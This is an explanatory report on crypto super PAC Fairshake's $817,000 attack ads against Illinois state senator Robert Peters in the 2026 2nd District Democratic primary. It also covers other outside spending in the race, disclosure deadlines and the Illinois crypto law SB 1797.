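# The "corporate pawn" ads against Robert Peters in the 2026 Illinois 2nd District primary

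## The open House seat, the candidates and the rules on outside money

In February and March 2026 Fairshake, a political committee financed by cryptocurrency companies and investors, spent about $817,000 against Robert Peters, an Illinois state senator seeking the Democratic nomination for an open seat in the US House of Representatives. It sent voters mail calling him a "corporate pawn" on the grounds that he had accepted almost $140,000 in "corporate money" and a contribution from a hedge fund executive. The label was an odd fit for Peters, who, as the news site Semafor (2026) pointed out, had campaigned twice for Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and had joined the Democratic Socialists of America. Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner, won the primary on 17 March. Jesse Jackson Jr., who had once held the seat, came second, and Peters came third with about 12 percent.

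### The district and the vacancy

Robin Kelly, a Democrat, had represented Illinois's 2nd Congressional District since 2013. In May 2025 she announced that she would run instead for the US Senate seat of Dick Durbin, who was retiring. She lost that race, according to CBS News' *Illinois election for 2nd District in U.S. House will replace Robin Kelly* (2026). Her predecessor, Jackson, resigned from the House in November 2012, and Kelly won more than half the vote in a 16-person special primary the next year, according to Capitol News Illinois. The 2026 primary was the first since then without a sitting member on the ballot.

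The district starts in Kenwood, on Chicago's South Side, and includes south suburbs such as Chicago Heights, Dolton and South Holland. It then extends through Kankakee and farm country to Danville, more than 100 miles from the city, and west to Pontiac. Most of its voters are Black, but Axios' *Robin Kelly's Senate run fuels crowded primary in Chicago's 2nd District* (2026) noted that redistricting had pushed it further into rural Illinois than in Jackson's day. The candidates therefore had to appeal to rural voters as well. IPM News' *Crowded field of candidates hoping to represent district* reported that Jackson was in Danville in November 2025, arguing that a new airport in the south suburbs would help farmers ship their goods and make up for a UPS facility that had closed in the surrounding county.

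The winner of the Democratic primary in the 2nd District can expect to go to Congress. A Republican last held the seat in 1953, according to Heartland Signal's *Donna Miller projected to win Illinois 2nd District seat* (2026). Kelly won her last race, in 2024, by 68 percent to 32, and the main election forecasters rated the 2026 contest "Solid Democratic". The Republican nominee, Mike Noack, ran unopposed in his primary. In November Miller claimed victory over Noack and an independent, Ashley Banks, according to La Vie Zine's *2026 election results* (2026), a repost of a local television report.

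Illinois lets voters choose which party's primary ballot to take, so any voter in the district could vote in the Democratic primary. The candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority, and Miller became the nominee with about 40 percent. Some states hold a runoff between the leading candidates when nobody reaches a set share of the vote. *Congressional pre-election reporting dates (2026)*, a calendar from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency to which federal campaigns and super PACs report their fundraising and spending, lists runoffs for Alabama, Georgia, Texas and several other states, but none for Illinois.

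With ten candidates and no runoff, a group running attack ads to stop one candidate does not have to build a majority for another. It only has to take a few points from its target, wherever those votes go. Candidates who appeal to the same voters can also divide their support and all lose. Semafor reported that in the 9th District, on the other side of Chicago, local Democrats believed pro-Israel groups were hoping two progressive critics of Israel would split the vote.

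### The candidates

Ten Democrats were on the ballot. Four days before the vote, *3 frontrunners, millions in super PAC spending crowd Dem primary race* (Wall, 2026) treated Peters, Miller and Jackson as the leading candidates.

Peters grew up in Hyde Park, the adopted son of a civil rights lawyer and a social worker. He told the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that he came to politics through the Great Recession, when he left college and could not find a job. He worked as an organizer for the People's Lobby, Chicago Votes and Reclaim Chicago, and he says he started the Coalition to End Money Bond, which campaigned against cash bail. In 2019 he succeeded Kwame Raoul, the new state attorney general, in a state Senate seat that Barack Obama once held. By 2025 Peters was majority whip and chair of the Labor Committee. He most often cites two laws, the one that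 ended cash bail in Illinois and the Healthcare Protection Act, which stopped insurers from making patients fail on a cheaper treatment before covering the one their doctor recommended.

He opened his campaign on 13 May 2025 with a promise to "take on the billionaires in charge of Washington". Isabel Miller (2025), in *Sen. Robert Peters launches bid to succeed Robin Kelly*, called the race a "free swing" for him because his state term runs until January 2029, so he could lose and keep his job. Sanders endorsed him, as did Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, Representative Ro Khanna of California and the Working Families Party. He supported Medicare for All and accused Israel of genocide in Gaza. He told the Chicago Maroon that he had more than 31,000 small donors, who gave less than $21 on average.

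Donna Miller had served on the Cook County Board since 2018. She had worked in health care for decades, chaired the board of Planned Parenthood of Illinois, and lost a race for the state Senate in 2012. She presented herself as a consensus builder who could work with Republicans. She told Wall that she already represented 27 percent of the congressional district and that Black women over 55, like her, were its largest voting bloc.

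Jackson had the best-known name. He is a son of the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson, and his brother Jonathan represents the neighboring 1st District. He held the 2nd District seat from 1995 until he resigned in 2012, after a diagnosis of bipolar II disorder and during an ethics investigation. In February 2013 he pleaded guilty to fraud charges for spending $750,000 of campaign money on personal items. Heartland Signal puts his time in federal prison at 17 months, and Ballotpedia's *Robert Peters (Illinois)* puts it at 23. He asked Joe Biden and Donald Trump for a pardon but had not received one when the campaign began. Before the race he hosted a talk show on the Chicago radio station WVON. He argued that the conviction could no longer hurt him because people who knew about it and still supported him had no more questions.

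Two of the other seven candidates held office. Willie Preston, a former union carpenter, was a first-term state senator and chaired the Senate's Black caucus. Yumeka Brown was a commissioner of the Metropolitan Water Reclamation District, which handles the Chicago area's wastewater. The remaining five were Adal Regis, Eric France, Patrick Keating, Toni Brown and Sidney Moore.

Among the leading candidates, Miller had $1.97 million in receipts through 25 February, Peters had $1.13 million and Jackson had $288,000, according to Ballotpedia. Miller's lead was recent, as she had raised only about $242,000 before October 2025 and then took in more than $1 million in the last three months of the year.

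### Super PACs and the limits on candidates

Federal law limits contributions to candidates. In this election, one person could give a House candidate $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A traditional political action committee, or PAC, could give $5,000 per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited amounts, but it may not give money or services to a candidate or coordinate its communications with one (Askarinam, Sweedler and Brown, 2026, *AIPAC faces test of its power in Illinois primary*). Its ads for or against a named candidate are "independent expenditures", which the group decides on and pays for without the campaign.

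The ban covers private planning, but candidates can still communicate with outside groups in public. They often post a "red box" on their websites, a passage with the messages they would like those groups to use. *AIPAC coordinates donors in Illinois House primaries* (Dayen and Grim, 2026) reports one on Miller's site. Jackson, who had the support of an artificial intelligence industry super PAC, described the same kind of understanding to Wall: "There's been no coordination, but they certainly heard my openness" to economic opportunity for the district.

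An interest group can also help a candidate within the contribution limits by encouraging many people to give directly. That money buys more advertising, because a 1972 law entitles candidates to lower rates than outside groups pay, sometimes by a factor of ten according to Dayen and Grim. Much of Miller's late fundraising surge seems to have come this way. The Peters campaign calculated that about $875,000 of her fourth-quarter receipts, or 83 percent, came from people who had given within four years to the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobbying group, or to its super PAC. Dayen and Grim, who write from the left and are openly hostile to AIPAC, checked the count against FEC data and confirmed it. The practice is legal, and Peters benefited from it too. The Progressive Change Campaign Committee openly endorsed him and asked its supporters to send him money,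 whereas AIPAC had not publicly endorsed Miller.

### When the public learns who paid

Super PACs must disclose both their spending and their donors, but they have to disclose spending much sooner. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee whose spending on a race reaches $10,000 must report it within 48 hours of the ad's appearance. When the election is less than 20 days away, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours.

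Affordable Chicago Now! (2026), a super PAC that supported Miller, filed one of these reports on the afternoon of 6 March. It lists two payments for direct mail, of $36,979.61 and $36,946.64, to a firm in Huntersville, North Carolina, and names Miller as the candidate the mail supported. It also gives a running total for the race, which was then $3,280,921.34. A reader could learn within a day or so how much the group was spending and on whom, but the form has no entry for where the money came from.

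A committee names its donors only in its regular reports. According to the FEC's *Supplemental filing information for PACs and parties (2026)*, a super PAC files these either monthly or quarterly. A quarterly filer that spends money on a primary must also file a report shortly before the vote, while a monthly filer keeps its usual schedule. The deadlines for the Illinois primary of 17 March were as follows.

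| Report | Content | Period | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour reports | Spending | To 25 February | Within 48 hours |
| 24-hour reports | Spending | 26 February to 15 March | Within 24 hours |
| Monthly, January | Donors and spending | To 31 January | 20 February |
| Pre-primary, quarterly filers only | Donors and spending | To 25 February | 5 March |
| Monthly, February | Donors and spending | 1 to 28 February | 20 March |
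| Monthly, March | Donors and spending | 1 to 31 March | 20 April |

The last two rows show the gap. A monthly filer that received its first check on 1 February could advertise for more than six weeks, and report every large payment on time, without naming any donor until 20 March, three days after the vote. It would not have to name March donors until 20 April.

Affordable Chicago Now! organized in January. It bought television time about a week after filing its founding papers, according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Dark Money Super PAC Dumps Cash into TV Ads* (2026). Its first ads were on the air by early February. On 27 February, Askarinam and colleagues wrote that the group had not yet had to disclose its funders and would not have to until after the primary. If so, it either had no January money to report or was not yet filing monthly. The Chicagoland Journal wrote that the law did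 not require the group to disclose its contributors at all. The law did require it, but voters would not have seen a disclosure before election day. Reporters had suspected for weeks that AIPAC was funding the group. On the Friday after the vote, new filings confirmed that AIPAC's super PAC had supplied part of the money, NBC News reported in *AIPAC super PAC funded big-spending Illinois groups*.

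Other groups have used disclosure deadlines in much the same way. Drop Site News' *Super PAC Network Backing Connie Chan Received Hundreds of Thousands from AIPAC* describes a California committee that registered on 1 May 2026 and whose first disclosure was due on 20 June, more than two weeks after the state's primary. Groups besides AIPAC also use new committees with local-sounding names. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money, told Michigan Public (2026) that this is "not an uncommon technique" among national super PACs.

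Fairshake did not need the gap, because it was an established committee with donors already on record. Semafor found that it had mostly advertised under its own name. WILL's *Why did super PACs spend millions lying to Illinois voters?* played one of its broadcast ads against La Shawn Ford, a candidate for another open Chicago seat, which included the statement that Fairshake was responsible for the content. A voter in the 2nd District who looked the committee up before 17 March could have found out that its money came from cryptocurrency, but could not have told this from the name "Fairshake" alone.

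## Who paid for the ads, and who else spent on the race

Three companies gave $128 million of the $129 million in new money that Fairshake had raised for the 2026 elections by early 2026. Coinbase, the largest cryptocurrency exchange in the United States, gave $56 million. Ripple, another crypto company, gave $48 million, and Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that invests in crypto and AI, gave $24 million. White (2026) reports these contributions in *Crypto super PACs have hundreds of millions ready to spend*. Fairshake also had $64 million left from 2024, when the same three companies were its top donors.

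Fairshake and its affiliates announced in January 2026 that they had $193 million in cash on hand, including both new and leftover money, according to Axios' *Leading crypto PAC has already raised $193M for 2026* (2026). The affiliates include Protect Progress, which spends in Democratic races, so not all of the money was meant for ads under Fairshake's own name. The total was nearly $60 million more than the group had spent in 2024, when it outspent every other single-issue PAC.

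Coinbase, the largest donor, had given $43 million before Peters entered the race in May 2025, and Fairshake decided afterward which candidates to spend it on. The dates of the gifts come from a tally that White's newsletter, Citation Needed, published later. The first five gifts in it together match White's total for Coinbase. The biggest was $23 million in bitcoin on 20 December 2024, and two more followed in March and April 2025.

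The $817,066 that Fairshake spent against Peters came to 0.42 percent of the January reserve, or about one dollar in every 236.

### The payments against Peters

Fairshake reported six payments against Peters to the FEC.

| Date reported | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | Direct mail | $41,027.28 |
| 25 February | Direct mail | $41,027.28 |
| 26 February | Media production | $13,850.00 |
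| 26 February | Media buy | $639,107.00 |
| 4 March | Direct mail | $41,027.28 |
| 11 March | Direct mail | $41,027.28 |
| **Total** | | **$817,066.12** |

Fairshake spent about 78 percent of the money on airtime, about 20 percent on the four mailings, and the rest on production, according to the filings. Press accounts mostly quoted the mailings, with their "corporate pawn" label, but Peters told WILL that television ads followed the first mailer.

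Fairshake reported the first mailing on 17 February, exactly four weeks before the primary. If it met the 48-hour reporting deadline, the mail went out no earlier than 15 February. Some of the coverage suggests a later start. Semafor's *Illinois primaries showcase the rise of the bizarro world super PAC* (2026) opens with Peters in a tricky spot "days ahead" of the primary, although it later dates the mail to a few weeks before the vote.

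The next filing, Fairshake's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), confirms that there was an earlier mailing. It was filed on 25 February and covers mail sent on 23 February. Fairshake had committed the money to Kinetic Campaigns, a Virginia firm, ten days before the mail went out. The report lists the committee's running total for the race as $82,054.56, exactly twice the price of one mailing.

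For the first week and a half, the campaign against Peters was small. About 80 percent of the money appeared in Fairshake's reports of 26 February, 19 days before the vote, which disclosed the media buy and the production costs together. Two more mailings followed in March. Follow the Crypto, a spending tracker that White maintains, lists further payments by Fairshake and Protect Progress up to 14 March, but the text messages, phone messages and ads they paid for were all about other Illinois candidates.

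The network spent much more against other Illinois candidates than against Peters. The 25 February report includes a mailing against La Shawn Ford in the 7th District, where Fairshake's running total had reached $1,619,692.30, about twenty times what it had spent on Peters. By 12 March it had spent $2.5 million against Ford, according to WBEZ's *Cryptocurrency, AI join in $31 million super PAC blitz* (2026). It spent $10 million against Juliana Stratton, the lieutenant governor, who was running for the US Senate, according to Moore's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* (2026).

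In the 2nd District, Fairshake only opposed Peters and bought no ads for Miller, Jackson or anyone else. Other groups paid to promote Peters's rivals.

### Affordable Chicago Now! and AIPAC

Affordable Chicago Now! was by far the biggest outside spender in the race. It reported spending $4,379,242.74 in support of Miller between 6 February and 11 March, more than five times what Fairshake spent against Peters. About 90 percent of that went to advertising space and time. The group also spent about $297,000 on eight mailings and $100,000 on phone outreach. Its spending grew as the vote approached, with its largest media purchase rising from $300,000 in its first report to $900,000 in its last, six days before the primary.

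None of this money paid for attacks on Peters. Dayen and Grim described the first television spot as a generic, positive biography of Miller with no mention of Israel. AIPAC's donors also gave directly to her campaign. At the start of 2026, they accounted for 72 percent of all the money it had received, according to Heartland Signal.

Before the vote, reporters could link the group to AIPAC only through the companies it hired, because it had to disclose its payees but not yet its donors. According to a February article in Common Dreams, The Washington Post found that the group's phone vendor had the same address as the phone-banking vendor of United Democracy Project, AIPAC's super PAC. NOTUS reported that Evanston Now, a local news site, also found a vendor in common. These links suggested a connection but did not establish who was funding the group, because political firms often work for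 many clients. United Democracy Project officials did not respond when NOTUS asked about the groups.

The confirmation came on Friday 20 March, three days after the primary, in filings covering Affordable Chicago Now! and Elect Chicago Women, a similar group that worked in neighboring districts. United Democracy Project, AIPAC's super PAC, had given the two groups $5.3 million of the $14.1 million they raised, NBC News reported, and its previous donors had given them millions more. Because the $5.3 million covers both groups, it does not show how much of Miller's advertising United Democracy Project paid for directly. Brendan Glavin of OpenSecrets later told Michigan Public that United Democracy Project or "other related sources" had substantially funded both groups.

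Patrick Dorton, a spokesman for United Democracy Project, then acknowledged the support, saying the super PAC had been "happy to support these local committees, along with Chicago donors". In the 7th District, by contrast, it spent about $5 million under its own name for Melissa Conyears-Ervin, who lost to Ford.

### Think Big and Jackson's support for AI

Jackson's outside support came from Think Big, the group that backs Democrats within Leading the Future, the AI industry's super PAC network. The network wants Congress to set a single national framework for AI, and one of its main goals is to override state AI laws. Leading the Future had not bought any election ads itself by late April 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026). It had instead given $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, which backs Republicans.

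Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on 14 February, lists two separate expenditures for Jackson, each of $555,568.06 to the same payee for digital advertising and production. Although the entries look like a clerical duplicate, they have different transaction numbers, and the ads went out on different dates, 13 and 16 February. The report gives the running total for the race as $1,111,136.12, the sum of the two, and its grand total is correct only if both entries count. Think Big also reported a matching pair for Melissa Bean, a former member of Congress running in the 8th District.

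Later payments for text messages and more digital advertising brought Think Big's total for Jackson to $1,395,163.10. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* puts the total at $1.43 million. By either count, Think Big spent more on Jackson than Fairshake spent against Peters, and all of it was supportive. Think Big paid for attacks in other races, including ads against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written an AI safety law.

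It is hard to tell who made the ads for Jackson. Think Big paid a Nevada company, Lantern Production Consultants LLC, which received almost 97 percent of the committee's nationwide spending. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that works on election law, asked the FEC to investigate. It said Lantern had existed only since 30 October 2025, used a mail center as its address and had no website or other apparent clients. The complaint alleges that Think Big uses Lantern as a shell to hide which firms do the work. The allegation is about where Think Big's money went, and its main funder, Leading the Future, is on the public record.

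Jackson published an opinion piece on the benefits of AI in January, and over the following weeks the network committed its $1.4 million, according to Heartland Signal. The timing does not prove that the article won him the support. His spokesman, John Digles, defended the support in a statement to The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, saying that underserved communities "must not miss another economic shift" and that some self-described progressives were promoting "regressive fear". He also said that AI should be regulated to meet those communities' needs.

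### The groups behind Peters and the overall balance

Outside groups also spent money to support Peters, though much less. Progressive Promise spent $210,000, nearly all on digital advertising. The Working Families Party's PAC spent $112,500, including $12,500 on mobile digital billboards. National Nurses United, a union, spent $100,000, and People's Action Power spent $30,000. The four groups spent $452,500 in total, a little over half of what Fairshake spent to defeat Peters.

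| Spender | Aim | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Chicago Now! | Support Miller | $4,379,243 | 61.5% |
| Think Big | Support Jackson | $1,395,163 | 19.6% |
| Fairshake | Oppose Peters | $817,066 | 11.5% |
| Four progressive and labor groups | Support Peters | $452,500 | 6.4% |
| American Dental Association | Support Miller | $71,870 | 1.0% |
| **Total** | | **$7,115,842** | **100%** |

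This was a lot of money by local standards. When the Chicago area last had open US House primaries, in 2022, super PACs spent $1.1 million supporting Jonathan Jackson and $1.5 million supporting Delia Ramirez, who both won, according to WBEZ.

Peters told WILL that he had faced "$5 to $7 million" from three super PACs. The three largest spenders in the table spent a total of $6.59 million, which is within that range. But only about 12 percent of that sum paid for ads against him. The rest promoted Miller or Jackson, who were also running against each other. The American Prospect described the AI money in this district as directly opposing AIPAC's. Heartland Signal's statement that the groups "funneled over $6 million against Peters" counts money spent promoting his opponents as money spent against him.

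When he conceded, Peters said that his side had been outspent by more than 11 to 1, according to The Chicagoland Journal's *Peters Concedes 2nd Congressional District Primary, Cites Heavy Super PAC Spending* (2026). The ratio depends on which money is counted. Outside groups spent almost 15 times as much against him or for his two main rivals as they did for him. Including the money that the three campaigns had raised by 25 February lowers the ratio to between five and six to one, because Peters raised more than $1 million and Jackson raised little.

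### Donors in common and the "MAGA-aligned" label

Andreessen Horowitz is the clearest financial link between the crypto and AI groups. Besides its $24 million for Fairshake, the firm had given $25 million to Leading the Future by early 2026, according to White. By late April that had grown to $50 million, and Campaign Legal Center also lists $25 million from each of the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The other large donors to Leading the Future were OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, who gave $12.5 million each. Coinbase and Ripple, which supplied about four fifths of Fairshake's new money, are not among the AI network's listed donors.

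The two networks also share a senior operative, Josh Vlasto, who was once press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer. Vlasto speaks for Fairshake and helps direct strategy at Leading the Future. He is Think Big's treasurer and signed its report on the Jackson ads. The American Prospect reported that he had modeled the AI effort on Fairshake's success in 2024. Peters told WILL that the crypto people "have a deep relationship with AI folks," which was accurate at least for one major donor and one strategist.

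In the same interview he said he had faced three "MAGA-aligned" super PACs, a reference to Donald Trump's slogan "Make America Great Again". (The station's machine-generated transcript has "mega aligned", but his concession statement refers to "Trump-aligned super PACs".) The description fits several of the donors better than it fits the committees.

It has the most support for the AI network. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, and the same amount to Leading the Future, and Moore calls Andreessen an ally of Trump. The network's campaign against state AI laws also matches the administration's position. But Leading the Future pays for ads for candidates of both parties, and an October 2025 NBC News story, cited by Campaign Legal Center, reported that the group's arrival annoyed the White House.

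Fairshake's record is more mixed. Its main donors want the same crypto legislation as the administration, and the industry as a whole has moved toward Trump. White counted $74 million from crypto companies and executives to Trump's PACs in the 2026 cycle, and found that 92 percent of the industry's contributions to candidates and partisan committees went to Republicans. But those totals include donors who had left Fairshake because it was not partisan enough. Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, who founded the crypto exchange Gemini, gave Fairshake $5 million in 2024 and nothing in this cycle. They put more than $21 million into the Digital Freedom Fund, which openly supports Trump's agenda. The exchange Kraken made the same switch with $1 million. White regards Fairshake's bipartisanship as a veneer, but in 2024 its network spent more than $10 million to help Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, beat a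 Republican in Michigan's Senate race.

There is less evidence linking Affordable Chicago Now! to Trump donors. NBC News traced its money to United Democracy Project and that group's past donors, but did not identify any of them as Trump donors. Dorton said that AIPAC wanted a "bipartisan pro-Israel majority" in Congress. Illinois's Democratic governor, JB Pritzker, took a view closer to Peters's, telling the Associated Press that he saw AIPAC as "an organization that was supporting Donald Trump".

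## What the crypto industry held against Peters

Fairshake's mail attacked Peters over his donors, but the group gave reporters a different reason for opposing him. He had voted for SB 1797, the August 2025 Illinois law that requires crypto companies to register with the state and follow consumer-protection rules. In February 2026 Fairshake told Politico that lawmakers who supported "draconian rules" risked undermining American competitiveness by encouraging a patchwork of state regulation, according to MEXC's *Crypto super PAC Fairshake moves to unseat Democrats over state crypto votes*, a repost of an article by the crypto news site AMBCrypto. The article quotes only "draconian rules" and paraphrases the rest. Fairshake later declined to comment for The Intercept's *Crypto Spends Big in Illinois House Races to Say Consumer Rights Supporters*.

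### What the law requires

SB 1797, the Digital Assets and Consumer Protection Act, covers companies that exchange, transfer or store digital assets for customers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0428*, the law as passed, requires any company that does this business with an Illinois resident to register with the state, wherever the company is based. The law exempts banks, shops that merely accept crypto as payment, and people who trade directly with each other, write crypto software or run the computers that validate transactions. It also does not apply to securities trading regulated by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or to futures and swaps under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

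The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR) runs the system. An applicant pays at least $5,000, submits its executives' fingerprints and lists any important litigation from the past ten years. The department must then find that the company and the people who run it are competent and fit to operate honestly. A registered company has to post a bond or fund a trust account, hold capital the department considers sufficient, and pay a share of the program's costs.

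Before doing business with a customer, the company must provide a fee schedule and disclose whether any insurance covers the customer's assets. It must also explain who is liable for a mistaken or unauthorized transfer and list its service outages from the past 12 months. A separate notice in bold type must state that Illinois has not approved or endorsed any digital asset. The company must also display a toll-free number where customers can reach a person.

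A company that holds customers' assets must keep enough of each type to cover everything it owes them. It must keep those assets apart from its own and may not lend or pledge them. If the company goes bankrupt, the assets remain in trust for the customers, and its other creditors cannot claim them.

When exchanges list a new asset, they must also certify that they have considered whether regulators would treat it as a security, disclosed their conflicts of interest, and assessed risks such as theft and price manipulation. They need only give notice if New York's financial regulator had approved the asset by the time the Illinois law took effect.

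The department can examine a company without warning, suspend its registration or order it to stop doing business in the state. It can fine an unregistered company up to $100,000 a day. Other violations carry fines of up to $25,000 per day or per act, or up to $75,000 in cases of fraud, deceit or negligence. The state attorney general can also enforce the customer protections, and customers can sue over them.

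The customer protections take effect on 1 January 2027, and the registration requirement on 1 July 2027. When Fairshake attacked Peters in February 2026, no company yet had to comply with any of these requirements.

### Peters's vote

Peters told WILL that he had co-sponsored the bill and voted for it, and the records support both claims. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB1797* (2025), the bill's official history, shows that he became a co-sponsor on 9 April 2025 and that the Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 17 the next day. It gives only the vote totals, but FastDemocracy's *DIGITAL ASSETS & CONS PROT ACT* (2025), a third-party copy of the roll calls, lists Peters as voting yes that day and again on 1 June, when the Senate accepted the House's changes by 41 to 15. He opened his campaign for Congress between the two votes.

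Peters had a small part in the law. Mark Walker, another Democratic senator, had introduced the bill in February and handled it throughout. Peters was one of 14 senators who added their names to it, and five of them, including Peters, did so on the same day. He did not speak in the floor debate.

### The objection to state rules

The industry's case rests on crypto exchanges offering much the same service in every state. SB 1797 applies to a company in California or New York as soon as it takes an Illinois customer. If every state passed its own version, a national exchange could need fifty registrations and have to satisfy fifty regulators about its capital, its disclosures and the assets it lists. A large company might absorb the expense, but a start-up would find it harder.

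The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Transcript* (2025) records two Republican senators, Sue Rezin and Jason Plummer, making versions of this argument on 10 April 2025. Rezin argued that federal and state laws already dealt with fraud, money laundering and money transmission. She said Congress was considering legislation that would override the Illinois bill, and that the state should set up a working group instead of adding to a patchwork. The department had cited the 2022 collapse of FTX, a large crypto exchange, as a reason to act. Rezin replied that FTX's chief executive was in jail and that customers would reportedly get all their money back with interest, all under existing law.

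Plummer was more worried about losing business to other states. He said New York had adopted similar rules and "completely crushed" the growth of its crypto industry, while Wyoming and Nevada had taken a different approach and prospered. He also doubted the department could keep up with applications. It planned to start with two people and grow to ten, compared with 55 at New York's regulator.

Plummer gave no figures in the debate for New York's decline, so his main example remains unproven. His point about staffing was more concrete, since a company cannot lawfully operate without a registration and a slow regulator could keep it out of the market. Rezin's FTX example is less persuasive against this particular law, because the prosecution and repayments came after the exchange had failed, while the custody rules are meant to protect customers' assets before that happens.

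The law reduces some of the duplication. Companies already licensed in New York can get a conditional registration, and the department may make agreements with other states to speed up approvals. If federal law overrides any provision, that provision no longer applies. Congress could therefore replace much of SB 1797 with national rules, which gives the industry a reason to care how Peters would vote there.

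The industry's main hope in Congress was the CLARITY Act, a market-structure bill that would set federal rules for crypto exchanges and other intermediaries and decide which agency oversees which assets. AMBCrypto (2026) reported that the industry saw the Illinois legislation as conflicting with that bill. Fairshake presented its position as a matter of competitiveness, while The Intercept described the industry as wanting a single set of "looser regulations at the federal level". Both descriptions can be true, because a company may want a single rulebook that is also lenient.

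At least one crypto group that opposed SB 1797 later supported it. The Illinois Blockchain Association registered against the bill for a Senate committee hearing on 3 April, but by a House hearing on 28 May its lobbyist, Michael Frisch, had registered in favor, according to FastDemocracy. Coinbase, one of Fairshake's main donors, registered against it at both hearings. On 28 May the House committee also adopted an amendment that exempted software developers and people who help run a crypto network, provided they do not control transactions. Even Rezin is listed as voting yes on 1 June.

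### The case for the law

Supporters of the law pointed first to fraud. Illinois consumers lost $272 million in cases involving cryptocurrency in 2024, according to an FBI figure cited in the law firm Baker McKenzie's summary, *Illinois Enacts Crypto Consumer Protection Laws* (2025). When Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill, he accused the Trump administration of "letting crypto bros write federal policy". In *Gov Pritzker Signs Historic Legislation to Protect Consumers from Cryptocurrency Scams* (2025), the Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation argued that crypto customers should have protections like those in traditional finance.

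Walker presented the bill as good for the industry. He told the Senate that in a 2025 survey, only 23 percent of Illinois consumers trusted crypto as a way to invest or store wealth. He said companies could not grow until they dealt with fraud, and he compared the bill's requirements to sprinklers in an apartment building or a lock on a pawnshop's front door.

The fraud figure explains why legislators wanted to act, but it does not measure how much the law would save. As Walker acknowledged, the bill does not define any new kind of fraud. Scammers are unlikely to register with the state, so the law can affect them only indirectly, by requiring registered companies to run programs against fraud and money laundering. It protects customers more directly when their own exchange misuses deposits or fails.

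Federal law offered less protection on that second point. Congress had passed a major bill on stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a steady value, according to Axios' *Crypto industry quietly powers negative campaign ads in Illinois*. But it had not finished the broader rules for exchanges. The SEC could supervise securities trading and the CFTC could supervise futures, but for ordinary purchases of assets such as bitcoin, the CFTC could mainly pursue fraud and manipulation after the fact. SB 1797 was drafted with this gap in mind. Under the law, a company does not escape state supervision just because a federal agency can punish fraud in its market.

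The federal bill was still in committee when Fairshake began its campaign. The Senate Agriculture Committee had advanced a version along party lines on 29 January 2026, after Republicans rejected an amendment against fraud at crypto ATMs, according to Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin Statement On Senate Agriculture Committee Advancing Partisan Crypto Market Structure Legislation* (2026). In May the Senate Banking Committee was about to consider another version. Transparency International U.S.'s *Law Enforcement, National Security, Anti-Scam, and Anticorruption Leaders Warn Congress* (2026) argued that this version left loopholes for fraudsters and sanctions evaders. The industry was therefore asking Illinois to defer to disputed federal rules that did not yet exist.

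Illinois went further that summer with a 0.2 percent tax on crypto transactions, due to begin in January 2027. The Block's *CFTC's Selig says Illinois lawmakers 'decided they know better' on crypto tax* reported that the CFTC's chair, Michael Selig, said the state's lawmakers had "slammed the brakes on technological progress". Pritzker signed the tax after the primary, so it cannot explain the ads against Peters.

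### Stand With Crypto's grades and Fairshake's choice not to back a rival

Stand With Crypto, an industry advocacy group that grades politicians on their support for crypto, gave both Miller and Jackson an A. Neither had voted on SB 1797, because neither sat in the legislature. The Intercept reported that their grades were based on promises to pass legislation the industry wanted. The group listed Ford as "somewhat against" crypto, a rating MEXC tied to his vote for SB 1797.

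The grades therefore reflect both what candidates have done in office and what they say they will do. A candidate with no record on crypto can earn an A by promising to support the industry, while a legislator is also graded on past votes. The A grades for Miller and Jackson show that the industry expected them to be friendly, but not that either had made a deal with Fairshake. Their campaigns did not respond to The Intercept's questions about the ratings.

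The two grades may explain why Fairshake opposed Peters without supporting anyone. If the group found both of his main rivals, Miller and Jackson, acceptable, it had no reason to spend money helping one beat the other. Wealthy outside groups were also already backing both candidates.

Axios gave a more general explanation, that Fairshake "doesn't formally support candidates" and only targets those it considers unfriendly. But its network did support candidates elsewhere in Illinois, though it chose not to in the 2nd District. Fairshake and Protect Progress spent millions supporting two candidates for the US Senate, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly, according to Brown (2026) in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*. The crypto groups also supported Melissa Bean in the 8th District and Representative Nikki Budzinski in the 13th, according to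 White in *90% of crypto's Illinois primary spending failed to achieve its objective*.

### Whether the vote explains the attack

Fairshake's statement to Politico is the best evidence that Peters's vote led to the ads, because Fairshake paid for them. The attack on Ford, who voted for the same law, is further evidence. Local reporting also connected the vote to the ads. In *Super PACs funding many political ads ahead of Illinois primary election*, Schulte (2026) wrote that Ford had no idea his vote would later cause him trouble.

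But 39 senators and 76 representatives voted for the bill when it first passed their chambers, and several of them ran for Congress in 2026. Besides Peters and Ford, they included Willie Preston, who ran in the same primary as Peters, and Laura Fine, Mike Simmons and Hoan Huynh, who ran in the 9th District. White's account of the crypto groups' Illinois spending lists none of these last four as a target.

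| Candidate | Race | Vote on SB 1797 | Co-sponsor | Fairshake spending against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Peters | House, 2nd District | Yes | Yes | $817,066 |
| Willie Preston | House, 2nd District | Yes | No | None listed |
| La Shawn Ford | House, 7th District | Yes | No | About $2.5 million |
| Laura Fine | House, 9th District | Yes | No | None listed |
| Mike Simmons | House, 9th District | Yes | Yes | None listed |
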